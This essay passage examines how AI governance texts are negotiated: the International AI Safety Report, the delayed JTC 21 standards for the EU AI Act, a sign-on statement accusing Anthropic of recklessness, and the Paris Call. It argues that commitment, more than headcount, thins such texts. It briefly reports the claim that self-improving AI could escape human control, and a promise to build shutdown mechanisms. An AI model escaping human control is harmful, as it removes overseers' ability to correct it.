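Under the procedures in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers should try to reach consensus and explain where and why experts disagree. If differences remain, they can note the dissenting views. No objector has a veto, so the writers don't have to weaken a finding to get everyone's agreement. A government can complain about a finding but can't remove it. Governments have much more power over the best-known climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

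BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the second edition of the report has 220 pages and 1,451 references. Length alone is weak evidence that the writers committed themselves to much, since a report that sets out both sides of each dispute gets longer as people disagree more. They also left out the most contentious question, which policies to endorse. Neither the report nor its panel endorses any, so nominating a panel member does not commit a country to anything.

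### Why Europe's AI standards are late

European standards can determine how companies build and test their products, unlike research agendas, which companies can ignore. In 2021, CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, set up a joint committee called JTC 21, which is writing technical standards for the European Union's AI Act. Once the EU lists one of these standards in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers.

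JTC 21 is also far bigger than the groups at Asilomar and Singapore. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that JTC 21's May 2025 meeting brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries, and that over 1,000 more sit on the national committees that follow its work. The experts draft standards in working groups by consensus. National standards bodies can then comment on each draft in a public enquiry, which is normally followed by a formal vote.

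The standards were due by August 2025. That April, CEN and CENELEC said the work would run into 2026, partly to "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders", as Euronews (2025) reported. According to a presentation to the Council of the EU, the standards were highly technical and the first of their kind, and reaching agreement took time. The committee had also attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard. Growth of this kind slows a committee in a way that counting messages or pairs of people does not capture, because newcomers have to learn the procedure while the others wait.

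In autumn 2025 the technical boards that oversee the committee stepped in. First they cut the number of decisions. The European Trade Union Confederation, which publishes a newsletter on the process, reported in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) that on 30 September they put off all new proposals that were not directly linked to the AI Act request. In October they went further, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out:

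- They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts who were already active, to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments".
- A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version.

Several of the key people involved opposed this departure from consensus, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). Their opposition is understandable, since experts who used to have to agree to a draft can now only comment on it. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the small group would only consolidate existing work, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

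The last measure is the most worrying because an objection may be answered only after publication, which rough consensus would not allow. Someone could point out a real fault during the enquiry, and companies could still rely on the faulty standard until the next version came out. That may be better than leaving each company to interpret the law by itself, provided the next version arrives soon, but the committee that would write it has already fallen behind.

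Outsiders can't easily judge the arguments either, because CEN and CENELEC keep drafts in progress confidential (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). IETF working groups, by contrast, argue on public mailing lists. In December 2024 and January 2025, someone writing a report on the CEN and CENELEC process asked the European Commission about the transparency rules and the range of experts on JTC 21. The matter later reached the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

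The first draft, on how companies manage the quality of their AI systems, entered its public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC aim to have the standards available by the end of 2026, more than a year after the original deadline and five years after the committee began. That is also after August 2026, when the Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply. A published standard gives companies no legal protection until the Commission has assessed and listed it.

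### Signing or staying away

A group can avoid all of this by publishing a text and inviting people to sign it. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In three sentences, the signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of quietly weakening its safety promises. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within six days, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

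Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything", as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI to stop the most powerful systems from being built at all. Both could sign because the statement is specific about what is wrong with Anthropic but contains almost nothing on what to do about it. Readers "must reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, but they might do this by regulating the company, refusing to work there or building a competitor. Verdon would probably not have signed a call for a pause, nor Meindertsma a call for faster competition.

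People who disagreed with the statement didn't sign it and had no influence on its text. Anyone who accepted only two of its three sentences had to sign all three or none. This makes a sign-on statement quick and hard to block, which is useful to a minority that wants to be heard. But the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people agree. If 50,000 people read a statement and 2 per cent of them like it, it gets 1,000 signatures. Anthropic's supporters might collect as many for a statement with the opposite message. At Asilomar, the organisers asked everybody present, so the share who said no is at least roughly known.

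Six months after the meeting that led to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Hendrycks and at least four other contributors to it signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless. One of the four, Stephen Casper, had been a lead writer of the Consensus, and two Anthropic employees had also contributed. The signatories had not necessarily changed their minds, because the Consensus was about what to study and contributors didn't have to judge any company.

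The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also from November 2026, combines negotiation with signing. On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed the resulting declaration, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Canada's version calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

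The developers made one fairly firm promise, to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They will support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that did no outside testing could argue that it was keeping this promise. The signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help with serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign it, although the US Treasury secretary had joined the discussions.

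### Whether wide agreement thins the text

| Text | People involved | Who settled the wording | What they left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asilomar principles | Over 100 | The organisers, using surveys | Anything with under 90 per cent support |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Over 100 | A committee of eight | Policy research |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Over 100 experts and 32 nominees | The chair and the experts | Policy recommendations |
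| JTC 21 standards | Over 300, and 1,000 in national committees | Working groups, and a small group for six drafts | Some late objections, until the next version |
| Statement on Anthropic | Over 1,000 signatories | The organisers | A remedy |
| Paris Call | About 50 in the talks | Governments and companies | Deadlines and risk limits |

The number of people involved does not by itself explain how vague a text is. The Paris Call was written by the smallest group of the six, yet it is heavily hedged. JTC 21 is writing detailed requirements for the European standards with more than a thousand people looking on, although this detail has delayed the standards by years.

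How much agreeing commits each party to explains the pattern better. Three of the texts deal with whether outsiders should check AI systems. The Singapore contributors agreed within months that they wanted research into giving independent testers secure access. The companies in Paris had to promise something about their own models, and they qualified the promise twice in one sentence. JTC 21 has to define what a check consists of, in words that will have legal force, and its members have been arguing for years. Staff of Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to both editions of the Singapore Consensus, but neither Google nor Meta signed the Paris Call. This fits the explanation, although the parties are not quite the same, because an employee who comments on a research agenda does not commit her employer.

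An earlier summit, in Paris in February 2025, provides the best evidence that the number of signatories matters too. Its final statement had 62 signatories, 32 more than the Bletchley declaration of 2023, but no concrete measures, as Reporters Without Borders complained in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*. In the safety paragraph of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, the signatories note the voluntary commitments from previous summits and promise to "keep addressing" the risks AI poses to reliable information. However, the French hosts had already turned the summit towards innovation and investment, so 30 signatories might have produced an equally thin statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussions of risk as "excised", with companies presenting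 their safety plans in nearby hotels.

A statement can also lose signatories by leaving things out. The United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris AI summit statement in February 2025, partly because it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The United States refused for nearly the opposite reason, fearing that too much regulation would hold the industry back. Twenty-one months later the United Kingdom signed the Paris Call, which covers safety in more detail. No single amount of content would have suited both governments in 2025, so cutting alone could not have won them both over.

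Six or seven well-known texts are a small sample, and they differ in subject, date and size. The sample also includes only groups that reached agreement. Groups that fail to agree usually publish nothing, so nobody can count how many stronger texts were abandoned.

Researchers who wanted a common standard for inspecting AI models could expect to agree on testing methods fairly quickly. They would probably struggle to agree on which companies must submit to inspection and what happens to a model that fails, but they could publish a standard without dropping those clauses. As at Asilomar, they could survey all participants on each version of each clause, but they would set the threshold in advance and publish the failed versions too. A government might then learn that 95 per cent of participants supported unannounced inspections and only 60 per cent wanted to block the release of a model that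 failed one. It could still adopt the second idea, knowing how many of the experts were against it.
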